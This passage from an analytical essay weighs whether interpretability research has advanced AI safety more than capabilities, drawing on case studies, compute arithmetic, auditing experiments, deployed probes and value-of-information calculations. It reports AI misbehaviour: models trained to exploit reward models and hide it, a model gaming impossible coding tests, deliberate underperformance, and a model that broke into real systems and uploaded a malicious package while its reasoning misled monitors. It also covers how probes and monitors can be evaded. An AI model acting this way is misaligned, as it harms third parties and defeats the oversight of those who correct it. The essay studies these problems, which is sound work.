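Orgad and colleagues describe such work along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a vague suggestion to full implementation details. Validation is how well tests support the usefulness of that action outside interpretability. They grade individual pieces of research, but for estimating C it makes more sense to grade a finding together with the design that used it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed no architecture and would score low on both dimensions if graded alone.

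| Finding and use | Concreteness | Validation | How close others were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, in H3, Hyena and Based | High | High, but only for small models | One recall task since 2016, hybrids by mid-2022 |
| Attention sinks, in gpt-oss | High | Low in public | Three groups within about three months |
| Abnormal patches, in image models with registers | High | High | Unknown |
| Logit lens, in early exit | High | High | Others had the idea first |
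| Probes, as training rewards | High | Medium: one model, one kind of error | Unknown |

Every case in the table is highly concrete, because the table only lists things that people built. Validation is more useful for comparing the cases, since it differs between the registers and the learned number in gpt-oss. Neither dimension reflects the size of the effect or the information in the last column. Early exit, for example, scores high on both, but interpretability may have contributed almost nothing to it.

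Potts credits interpretability with improvements including H3, Based, register tokens, the 2013 image classifier, better steering of language models, attention sinks and positional encodings, and writes that the full list would be very long. The list shows that interpretability sometimes improves models. It is weaker evidence of how much, because it counts a design that stayed in the laboratory the same as one that runs in a flagship model. Potts also uses positional encodings to answer Chan's objection that hand-built structure loses to scale. In that case, careful study of what models had learned led to a simpler and more scalable scheme, so findings need not lead to elaborate designs.

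### How far back to look

The answer also depends on how many years a study covers, as two American projects of the 1960s showed. In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense looked back about 20 years to trace the origins of 20 weapons systems. Its teams identified about 700 key events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of the events came from basic research without a practical aim.

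The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back as far as 50 years. Of about 340 key events, 70% came from research with no practical mission. Roughly 90% of that research was complete ten years before the innovation appeared, so a study that looked back only ten years would have missed nearly all of it.

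Besides covering different time windows, the two studies looked at different technologies, and weapons may depend less on recent science than medicines do. Each study's conclusion also suited its sponsor. Still, two competent teams traced technologies to their origins and reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

In AI, the length of the window can raise or lower the credit that interpretability research gets. With a one-year window, induction heads are among the main ideas behind H3. With a seven-year window, they share the credit with attention, linear attention and the 2016 recall task. A longer window has the opposite effect for Qwen3.5, because induction heads fall within a five-year window but not a one-year window. A study should therefore fix its window before choosing cases, and report how the answer changes when the window doubles.

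### Studying only the successes

The table so far includes only cases in which somebody built something. Suppose designers tried 10 architectures based on interpretability and 300 others, and that one of the 10 and six of the 300 reached leading models. Interpretability would have raised the success rate from 2% to 10%. If the one success had instead come from 200 architectures based on interpretability, the rate would be 0.5%, and interpretability would have been a worse guide than ordinary trial and error. A case study of the one success would not show which scenario was true.

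A commenter on the 2023 post generalised from two cases. Anthropic's exploratory work had led to H3, and a project aimed at models' values had led to a method for steering them. The commenter concluded that unfocused interpretability mostly helps capabilities and focused interpretability mostly helps safety. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on only these two cases, both chosen because they had produced results.

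A better study would list all the findings that interpretability researchers published in, say, 2022, draw 100 at random, and trace whether each was later used. Most would turn out to be unused, and success stories leave those out. As in the citation study proposed above, the most famous findings would need separate treatment. The study would still miss findings that companies used without publishing that they had.

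### Turning a saving into days

To compare cases, an analyst needs to convert each gain into months of acceleration, t. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, provide a historical rate. From 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8 to 9 months. With a halving time of 8.5 months, a finding that multiplies efficiency by g is worth

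8.5 × log₂(g) months of algorithmic progress

A 5% gain in efficiency (g = 1.05) comes to 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If the finding instead cuts the compute needed by 5%, g is 1/0.95 and the result is 19 days. The 18-day figure varies from 11 to 30 days across the researchers' 95% range for the halving time, which is roughly 5 to 14 months.

The 18-day figure accounts only for algorithmic progress, but AI also improves because developers spend more on compute. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that compute budgets doubled every six months. With both trends combined, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months, so a 5% gain brings a given level of capability forward by only about a week. A week is therefore a better estimate of t than 18 days.

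The lead is also temporary. If another team would have found the same saving six months later, a model trained in those six months reaches a given level about a week sooner. Later models arrive when they would have anyway, unless developers used the head start to make further progress. A finding therefore adds to C mainly if something dangerous becomes possible while the lead lasts.

By the same arithmetic, the factor of 1.16 for Kimi Linear's whole hybrid design equals 55 days of algorithmic progress, or about 23 days once spending is included. If induction heads account for a tenth of the gain, their share is two or three of those 23 days.

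### How much room is left for interpretability

Another approach is to start with the overall progress in training language models and ask how much of it interpretability could explain. Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the performance gains in the period they studied to better algorithms and the rest to greater scale. They warn that their method can't measure the effect of individual innovations.

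Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the gains from algorithmic progress by experiment. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023. In the current version of the paper, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale because gains multiply. One is the move from LSTMs, an older recurrent design, to Transformers (352 times). The other is the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its training data (3.7 times). Both changes produce larger gains as compute grows. The remaining changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

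Interpretability had little to do with inventing the Transformer. If the Chinchilla rule doesn't count as interpretability either, the field contributed at most that factor of 2.6, which is about a year of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. If interpretability accounted for a tenth of that year, it would have contributed five weeks of progress in more than a decade.

Whether scaling laws count as interpretability is disputed, and the answer matters more here than any case in the table. A definition that requires looking inside a model excludes the Chinchilla rule. Including it more than doubles the room available, because the rule alone is worth 16 months by the same conversion. Ho and colleagues estimate its value at 2 to 4 times, which gives a similar result.

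The experiments also show why adding up case studies, such as the improvements on Potts's list, would overstate their combined effect. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold gain because several of them saved some of the same work.

The ceiling is uncertain even for the years it covers. The reconstruction is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. If many small, untested innovations make up that gap, the most that interpretability could have contributed rises from one year to nearly three. But the larger estimate may be too high, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that it overstates progress by about a factor of ten. Their own experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach 2023.

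There are stronger reasons to doubt that the ceiling still holds. Research on induction heads became public in December 2021, so nearly all of the study period had passed before researchers understood much about how language models work internally. The study measures training compute, but hybrids and early exit mostly save compute when a model is in use, and better positional encodings matter mainly because they allow longer texts. It also leaves out reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and think at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as ten times more training compute. Probes used as rewards act on the reinforcement learning stage. The study does not count gains from choosing better training data, which interpretability has helped with in at least one field. Orgad and colleagues describe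 a robotics project that got record results from a third of the data by using influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model.

Finally, algorithmic progress was extremely concentrated. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8 times in the smallest comparison, 77 times at 2017 scale and 352 times at 2023 scale, the last equivalent to six years of algorithmic progress. A toy task that helped someone recognise the next such architecture while it still looked unremarkable would add far more to C than every case in the table.

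## Evidence that interpretability has made models safer

To show that their H3 layer worked, Fu and colleagues could train it and its rivals and compare the scores. A safety tool is harder to judge because its benefit is harm that never happens. Suppose a company releases ten models a year, and one model in fifty has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster. A perfect auditing tool would prevent one disaster every five years on average. But a company without the tool would have an 82% chance of avoiding disaster in any given year, so one year without a disaster would be weak evidence that the tool worked.

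Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as how often an auditor finds a problem deliberately planted in a model or how often a probe flags a dangerous request. Many such test scores exist, but there is much less evidence about whether models became safer because of this work.

### A game with four teams

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unwanted goals and behaviours in a model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on such audits, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model learned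 to do whatever it believed would get a high score from reward models, including things that its training had never rewarded.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

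The three successful teams had the model's weights, which let them study its internals, but they also had the training data, so their success isn't clear evidence for interpretability. The data included the invented documents, which a plain text search could find. Between them, the teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing responses from the model, and searched the data. Nobody knows how they would have done with the data alone. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a 25% chance that it would be the one with restricted access.

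A fair test of the tools would give every team the same data and chat access but let only half of them look at activations. It would need many teams, because each team can audit a given model only once, after which it knows the answer.

### AI agents as auditors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which starts every audit with no memory of the last one. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

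The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it through either example conversations or documents that described the model as having it, a method inspired by the 2025 game. They then used either a weaker or a stronger kind of training to stop the model from confessing to it.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every target model in each of 13 set-ups, or about 11,600 audits in total.

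| Tool added to chat | Uses internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, from many AI-written openings | No | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, from many AI-written prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Target finishes answers that another AI began | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without using the model's internals. The second, which makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, comes from the 2025 game, so that study contributed at least as much to auditing without internals as to auditing with them.

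The set-ups that used model internals included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and "activation oracles", models trained to describe another model's activations in words. These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the matching targets trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 points for document-trained targets and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. The model in the 2025 game had also learned from documents, so its auditors may have faced the kind of target on which such tools work best.

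A tool can make an audit worse by wasting the auditor's time. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated. In other cases, the tool found the right evidence but the auditor missed its significance. One target model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to components related to programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating.

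Sparse autoencoders helped with one document-trained target model that was sceptical about AI regulation. The auditor detected this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that did not use the model's internals.

These results are evidence against the tools as used by Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. But a better auditor would probably also get more out of chat and the other outside tools, so it is hard to predict how the comparison would change.

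*AuditBench* also added each tool to plain chat one at a time, so its main comparison doesn't show how much an internals tool would help a developer who already has the best outside tools. Suppose the outside tools find 58 problems in 100 and an internals tool finds 40. The internals tool adds nothing if all 40 are among the 58, but if 15 of them are new, the developer finds 73 problems instead of 58. An internals tool with a mediocre average could therefore still be worth having.

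Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, from 2025, in which outside access was not enough for auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Other methods could therefore help, but the result doesn't show that interpretability would. Other audit experiments provide little evidence about the value of examining internals because they test a whole audit at once. One example, on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is a January 2026 test of whether the company's pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly.

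### Comparisons with simpler methods

The most discouraging results for recent interpretability research concern sparse autoencoders. In January 2025 a Stanford group published AxBench, which uses Google's open Gemma 2 models to test how well different methods detect a given concept in a text and steer a model to talk about it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The best methods for detection included taking the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept.

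Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results. It had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples, and found that ordinary linear probes did better. This was one of the disappointing results that later led the team to change its research direction.

Linear probes and differences in average activations also read a model's internals, so these results count against one interpretability technique that takes a lot of compute and in favour of two that take little. Prompting was the only method from outside interpretability that beat the interpretability methods, and it did so only at steering. An estimate of S for the whole field can still include whatever probes achieve.

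Most of the credit belongs to older research, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the popularity of probing to studies between 2015 and 2018, years before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. If a probe prevents a disaster in 2027, a funder shouldn't credit the sparse autoencoder research of 2024 unless that research improved the probe or led the company to use it.

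Comparisons published since then are more mixed. One use of interpretability is model diffing, or finding how a new version of a model differs from the old one. Elias Kempf and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a language model that compares the two versions' answers does about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

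Minder and colleagues studied narrowly fine-tuned models. Narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually clear trace in the activations, whereas a developer comparing two releases of a commercial model would face thousands of changes at once. Their result may therefore apply more to artificial test models than to the audits that matter for safety.

### A real audit: Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-documented use of interpretability for safety on a leading model is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, its measured misalignment rose. Henry reports that, without this intervention, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. When the researchers steered it away from several patterns of activation that they thought carried this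 suspicion, it misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios under most settings, and in 8% to 9% at worst. Steering along random directions had no such effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the change.

It is unclear whether the corrected score changed any decision. Even the worst result under steering was slightly better than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also thought that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, which is less alarming than the model behaving well only to pass.

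A check can be valuable even if it ends up changing nothing. If there was a 2% chance that steering would reveal behaviour bad enough to stop the release, the check's expected benefit was 2% of the harm that stopping would have prevented. This benefit counts towards S because S is an expected value. But nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have stopped the release, or how likely that result seemed beforehand.

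Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise without using interpretability. Anthropic published work on this in January and March 2026, including giving its automated auditor real resources from deployed systems. If realistic tests would have led to the same correction a few months later, interpretability only made the correction happen sooner. Steering may keep its advantage if models learn to recognise even realistic tests, and Nanda considers the steering work impactful partly because it addresses a problem that had only just become possible to study.

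### Probes in deployed systems

Probes have gone further into practical use than other interpretability tools, since companies now run them on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The researchers found that existing probes often failed when a harmful request was buried in a very long text, and they developed designs that worked better on such texts.

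The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. A probe takes much less computing power because it reuses numbers the main model has already calculated. Anthropic gave this as the reason for testing classifiers of this kind in June 2025.

Whether saving money on monitoring adds to S depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Suppose a second model catches 90% of the harmful requests it reads, but the company can afford to run it on only a tenth of its traffic, so it catches 9% of all harmful requests. A probe that catches 70% and runs on all traffic would be a large improvement. But if the company would have paid to run the second model on all its traffic, switching to the probe saves money and makes the service less safe. Companies can avoid this choice by using a probe to screen everything and sending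 suspicious cases to the second model. To estimate S, an outsider would need to know the monitoring budget and how many harmful requests each design missed.

Probes may also fail when someone tries to defeat them. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall to zero, but the attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and most people who misuse a chatbot have neither. The result is more worrying for a model that might learn to evade a probe during its own training.

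### What incident investigators used

In his December 2025 talk, Nanda described another use that he thought interpretability researchers were well placed to attempt. Suppose a company catches a model putting a serious security flaw into its monitoring code. The model may be malicious or just confused, and the company won't respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for one or the other. Within a year, several companies had incidents of roughly this kind.

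In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this in its first report in July. By September, the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

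Interpretability contributed only a little to that change of mind. Anthropic mainly read what the model had written and done. It also restarted the model from chosen points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Analysis of the model's activations "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion without this analysis.

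The assessment also records that Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. If those audits included interpretability, as the audit of Sonnet 4.5 did, interpretability did not help in this case. The assessment adds that monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation misled them too. Anthropic's other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads activations instead of prose seems well suited to cases where the written reasoning is misleading, but to make models safer it would have to catch something that the blocking monitors miss.

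The inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of an investigation without interpretability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the agents' transcripts and message board, and on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so nobody could have recorded its activations. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other agents, but only through an interface meant for generating text.

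OpenAI's own inquiry was outside the scope of their report, which therefore can't show what OpenAI's staff did.

It is unclear how much studying the models' internals would have added. The agents often wrote down what they were doing and why, and the investigators' biggest difficulty was the amount of text. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. A probe might have helped the investigators choose which transcripts to read closely, though nobody has tested this. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, which is also the minimum access needed to study activations.

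### Is there a success story yet?

In August 2025 Potts wrote that interpretability still had no safety success story, and that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely on large-scale behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the following month, fits this forecast well, since the behavioural test failed and researchers used activations to repair it.

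Potts's verdict now needs some qualification, because interpretability plays some part in practical safety work. Developers have used it to correct a safety test, monitor real traffic and investigate incidents. Deployed probes are the strongest candidate for a success because they can trigger a response automatically. But nobody has published a case documenting a harm that interpretability prevented and other available methods would not have, so Potts is still right by that stricter standard.

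*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Fazl Barez and colleagues, November 2026), a recent assessment from within the field, is also cautious about whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Its introduction says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly. It also discusses how interpretability could do harm, for example by giving developers false confidence in a partial or incorrect explanation. Such harm counts as a negative term in S. If an audit that uses model internals finds nothing and the company therefore cancels a month of behavioural testing, the audit may leave the model less safe.

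The amount of harm present models could do also limits S. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophe from misaligned models is unlikely. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they can use without anyone noticing. It uses the results of alignment audits later, as one of four supports for the claim that severe misalignment has not gone undetected.

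METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

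If METR is right, interpretability can't yet have prevented much catastrophic harm, because there was little to prevent. Suppose the models of mid-2026 had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even a perfect auditing tool could have removed only that 0.1%. The same tool could remove fifty times as much risk from a model with a 5% chance, so S could be low today and high in two years. This argument doesn't apply to smaller harms, such as the break-ins of 2026, which did happen and which interpretability did not stop.

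### How large a trial would have to be

A randomised trial could at least show whether access to a model's internals helps auditors find problems. One group of audits would use the best tools that don't require this access, and the other would use the same tools plus the internals. Everything else, including the auditor, the time limit and access to training data, would be the same.

The number of audits depends mostly on the size of the improvement that the trial should be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with internals, and p̄ is their average, the number needed in each group is

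n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 70%, the top of the fraction is 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs 93 audits.

If an audit takes four human researchers three days, 186 audits take 2,232 working days, or about ten years of work for one person. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to run more than sixty times as many audits. With that many audits, researchers can also detect smaller improvements. Detecting a rise from 40.2% to 46.9%, the gain from using model internals on their most favourable targets, takes about 860 audits in each group.

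Repeated audits of the same model provide less information than the same number of independent audits. Using only chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits of one target. If a target is very easy, all 16 audits tend to succeed, so the last 15 add little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of audits by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of audits per model and ρ is the correlation between audits of the same model. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 8.5, so the 896 audits in each *AuditBench* set-up provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

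Auditing every model both with and without access to its internals would recover some of the lost precision, because an easy target would then be easy in both groups. But if internals help with some kinds of problem and hinder with others, 14 behaviours would still be too few to establish the average effect, however many times the agent repeats each audit. A trial should therefore prioritise many different planted problems over repeated audits of the same ones.

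### What planted problems cannot show

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure success on problems that researchers had designed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A harmful tendency that emerged over months of ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to see, in which case the trial would make internals look more useful than they are in practice. The trial could also make them look less useful than they are, if real problems are harder to provoke through conversation than planted ones.

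A game in which every model has a planted problem also can't measure false alarms properly. Suppose 5% of real models have a serious hidden problem, and an audit catches 70% of those but raises the alarm about 20% of sound models. In 1,000 audits, 35 alarms will be correct and 190 will be false, so only 16% of alarms will be real. A developer who investigates a few false alarms may start to ignore every alarm. Steering towards honesty would be particularly dangerous here because it made models confess to faults they did not have. The trial should include models with nothing planted in them, and the auditor should be allowed to report that it found nothing.

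Developers could make these tests less artificial by using flaws that arose on their own. Anthropic, for instance, knows that Mythos 5 had a serious tendency that its pre-release audits missed. It could give the model to auditors who have not heard about the incidents, give half of them access to its internals, and compare how often each group finds the tendency. Few such models exist, and AI auditors trained on recent news might already know about the tendency, but a success would be more convincing than one on a planted flaw.

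Neither kind of trial measures harm. If using internals raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, auditors will find 20 more problems in every 100 flawed models. To estimate S from this, an analyst would also need to know how many released models have such flaws, how often the developer would fix them, and how much damage they would otherwise do. Those three numbers could easily affect S more than the 20-point increase does.

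## Combining the sources and choosing the next measurement

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether interpretability research helps safety more than capabilities: citations, surveys, company statements, case studies and tests of safety tools. The table compares them on the four tests a source would have to pass to reveal the sign of N.

| Source | Covers the relevant uses? | Ties them to interpretability? | Establishes what would have happened otherwise? | Puts S and C on one scale? |
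|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Published research only | Weakly, since most citations are background | No | No |
| Surveys | Partly, but few engineers have answered | By self-report | Barely: "slower", without a number of months | No |
| Company statements | Only what companies choose to publish | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Case studies | Public designs, mostly successes | Often strongly | Roughly, from dates | No, though some savings convert into days |
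| Tests of safety tools | Safety only, mostly planted problems | Yes, if only the tool differs | Partly, by comparison with simpler tools | No |

Case studies come closest to a common scale, because a 5% saving in compute equals about 18 days of algorithmic progress. But nobody has converted those days into an estimate of harm, or an auditor's success rate into an estimate of harm prevented. The sources also leave some effects out. Mosbach and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded any influence on regulation or on users' trust, both of which can change S without making a model more capable.

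### Why adding the sources together helps so little

Each source is strong where another is weak, so together they may give a reliable answer. Epidemiologists often combine imperfect studies in this way, which they call triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) explains that the approaches must have different main sources of bias, and that those biases must be unrelated. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions.

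The five sources don't meet this condition, because none reliably captures companies' unpublished decisions. Companies have the most reason to hide uses of interpretability for capabilities, so this shared gap probably makes C look smaller than it is.

Averaging reduces errors that are particular to each source, but not an error that they share. If k sources each have an error of their own with variance σ² and a shared error with variance τ², the error of their average has variance

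τ² + σ² / k

Suppose five sources each estimate how far interpretability has brought capable AI forward. Each estimate contains an error shared by all five sources and an independent error of its own, both with a standard deviation of three weeks. One source alone is typically off by 4.2 weeks, and the average of all five by 3.3 weeks. If the sources' total errors were unrelated, the average would be off by only 1.9 weeks.

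The sources also reuse the same examples. Induction heads appear in the 2023 forum debate, Potts's list of improvements, the case studies and the survey of successes by Orgad and colleagues. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears as a company statement, as a test of a safety tool and as one of the successes in that survey. Someone who reads all of these may think there is more evidence than there is, because they have read about the same architecture example and the same audit several times.

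*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance, rather than pooling whatever studies already exist. The approaches can differ in method, in the people they sample or in how they measure the same thing. For C, a researcher could compare a large laboratory's records with a survey of firms that sell interpretability. The laboratory has reason to hide capability uses, while the firms have reason to exaggerate them. If both sources showed large savings in training costs, the firms' exaggeration could not explain the savings in the laboratory's records.

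### How little one known case shows

Much of the argument so far concerns individual cases, such as whether anyone can name an architecture that came from interpretability. A likelihood ratio measures how much such a case should change your mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if N is negative, divided by its probability if N is positive. Multiplying your earlier odds that N is negative by this ratio gives your new odds.

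Suppose you think N is equally likely to be negative or positive, and then learn that designers built a model using an interpretability finding. There are hundreds of interpretability papers and many designers looking for ideas, so somebody would probably have used at least one finding whether N was negative or positive. Say the probability of hearing about such a case is 95% if N is negative and 90% if it is positive. The ratio is about 1.06, so the probability that N is negative rises from 50% to 51.4%.

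Ten independent cases of this kind would raise it to 63%. But H3, Hyena and Based came from one circle of researchers, so they count for much less than three independent cases.

Finding no case would be more informative. On the same numbers, the chance of hearing of no case is 5% if N is negative and 10% if it is positive, so finding none would lower the probability that N is negative from 50% to 33%. It was therefore reasonable for Hendrycks to ask for an example in 2023, even though producing one settles very little. The same reasoning applies to examples of interpretability helping safety, because we would expect a few companies to have used it in an audit even if it does more harm than good.

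Knowing how often something happens can shift a belief much further than knowing of a single case. Suppose researchers draw 100 findings at random and learn that developers used at least 12 of them to make training cheaper. If that result has a 60% chance when N is negative and a 10% chance when N is positive, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a 50% prior probability that N is negative rises to 86%.

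### What a measurement is worth

A funder can choose among possible measurements by calculating the value of information for each one. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines this as the expected net benefit of a decision made with the new information, minus the expected net benefit of the decision you would make now. By this definition, information that could not change the decision has no value.

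Suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for a programme of interpretability research, and not paying has a value of zero. The programme is certain to prevent 2 units of harm through its safety benefit, but it has a 5% chance of causing 20 units of harm by advancing capabilities, and otherwise causes none. The expected harm is 1 unit, so N is 1 on average and the funder should pay. If a study revealed beforehand how much harm the programme would cause, the funder would still pay in 95% of cases. In the other 5% they would refuse and avoid a net loss of 18 units, so the study is worth 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 units.

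*A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the calculation. The value of perfect information is what knowing everything would be worth, and no study can be worth more than that. The value of partial perfect information is what knowing one quantity exactly, such as C, would be worth. The value of sample information, which a funder needs when choosing between real studies, is what a particular study is expected to add with its limited data.

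### A worked example

Now suppose that S and C are both uncertain, normally distributed and independent. S has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and C has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. N then has a mean of 2 − 1 = 1 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, which gives it a 58% chance of being positive. Without more information, the funder should pay for the research and can expect a net benefit of 1.

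A study would give the funder a new estimate of N. Nobody knows in advance what that estimate will be, but its average is 1, and its variance equals the amount of variance that the study removes. If μ is the current mean of N and σ² is the variance removed, then for positive μ the study is worth

V = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The formula comes from the unit normal loss integral, which Raiffa and Schlaifer first discussed in the 1960s, according to Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*. For a study that removes 75% of the variance in C, σ² is 0.75 × 16 = 12.

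| What the study removes | σ | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the variance in C | 3.46 | 0.94 |
| 75% of the variance in S | 2.60 | 0.61 |
| 25% of the variance in C | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| All uncertainty about S and C | 5.00 | 1.53 |

If both studies work equally well, the funder should study C first because C is more uncertain. But if secrecy prevents the study of C from removing more than 25% of the variance, that study is worth only 0.40, and the funder should study S first. The two studies are worth the same when the study of C removes 42% of the variance.

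Even without secrecy, a study might remove less than 42% of the variance in C, because C also depends on h, the harm from each month of acceleration, which can't be learned from company records. If someone is so unsure about h that knowing t exactly would remove only 40% of the variance in C, they should study S first, even if every company opens its files.

The assumption that S and C are independent matters even more. Hobbhahn and Chan expected interpretability tools to become useful for safety and capabilities together. If the correlation between S and C is 0.5, evidence that S is higher also suggests that C is higher, and the good and bad news partly cancel. The value of studying S falls from 0.61 to 0.05, while the value of studying C falls from 0.94 to 0.45. Even when secrecy limits the study of C to 25% of the variance, its value is 0.15, which still ranks it ahead of the study of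 S.

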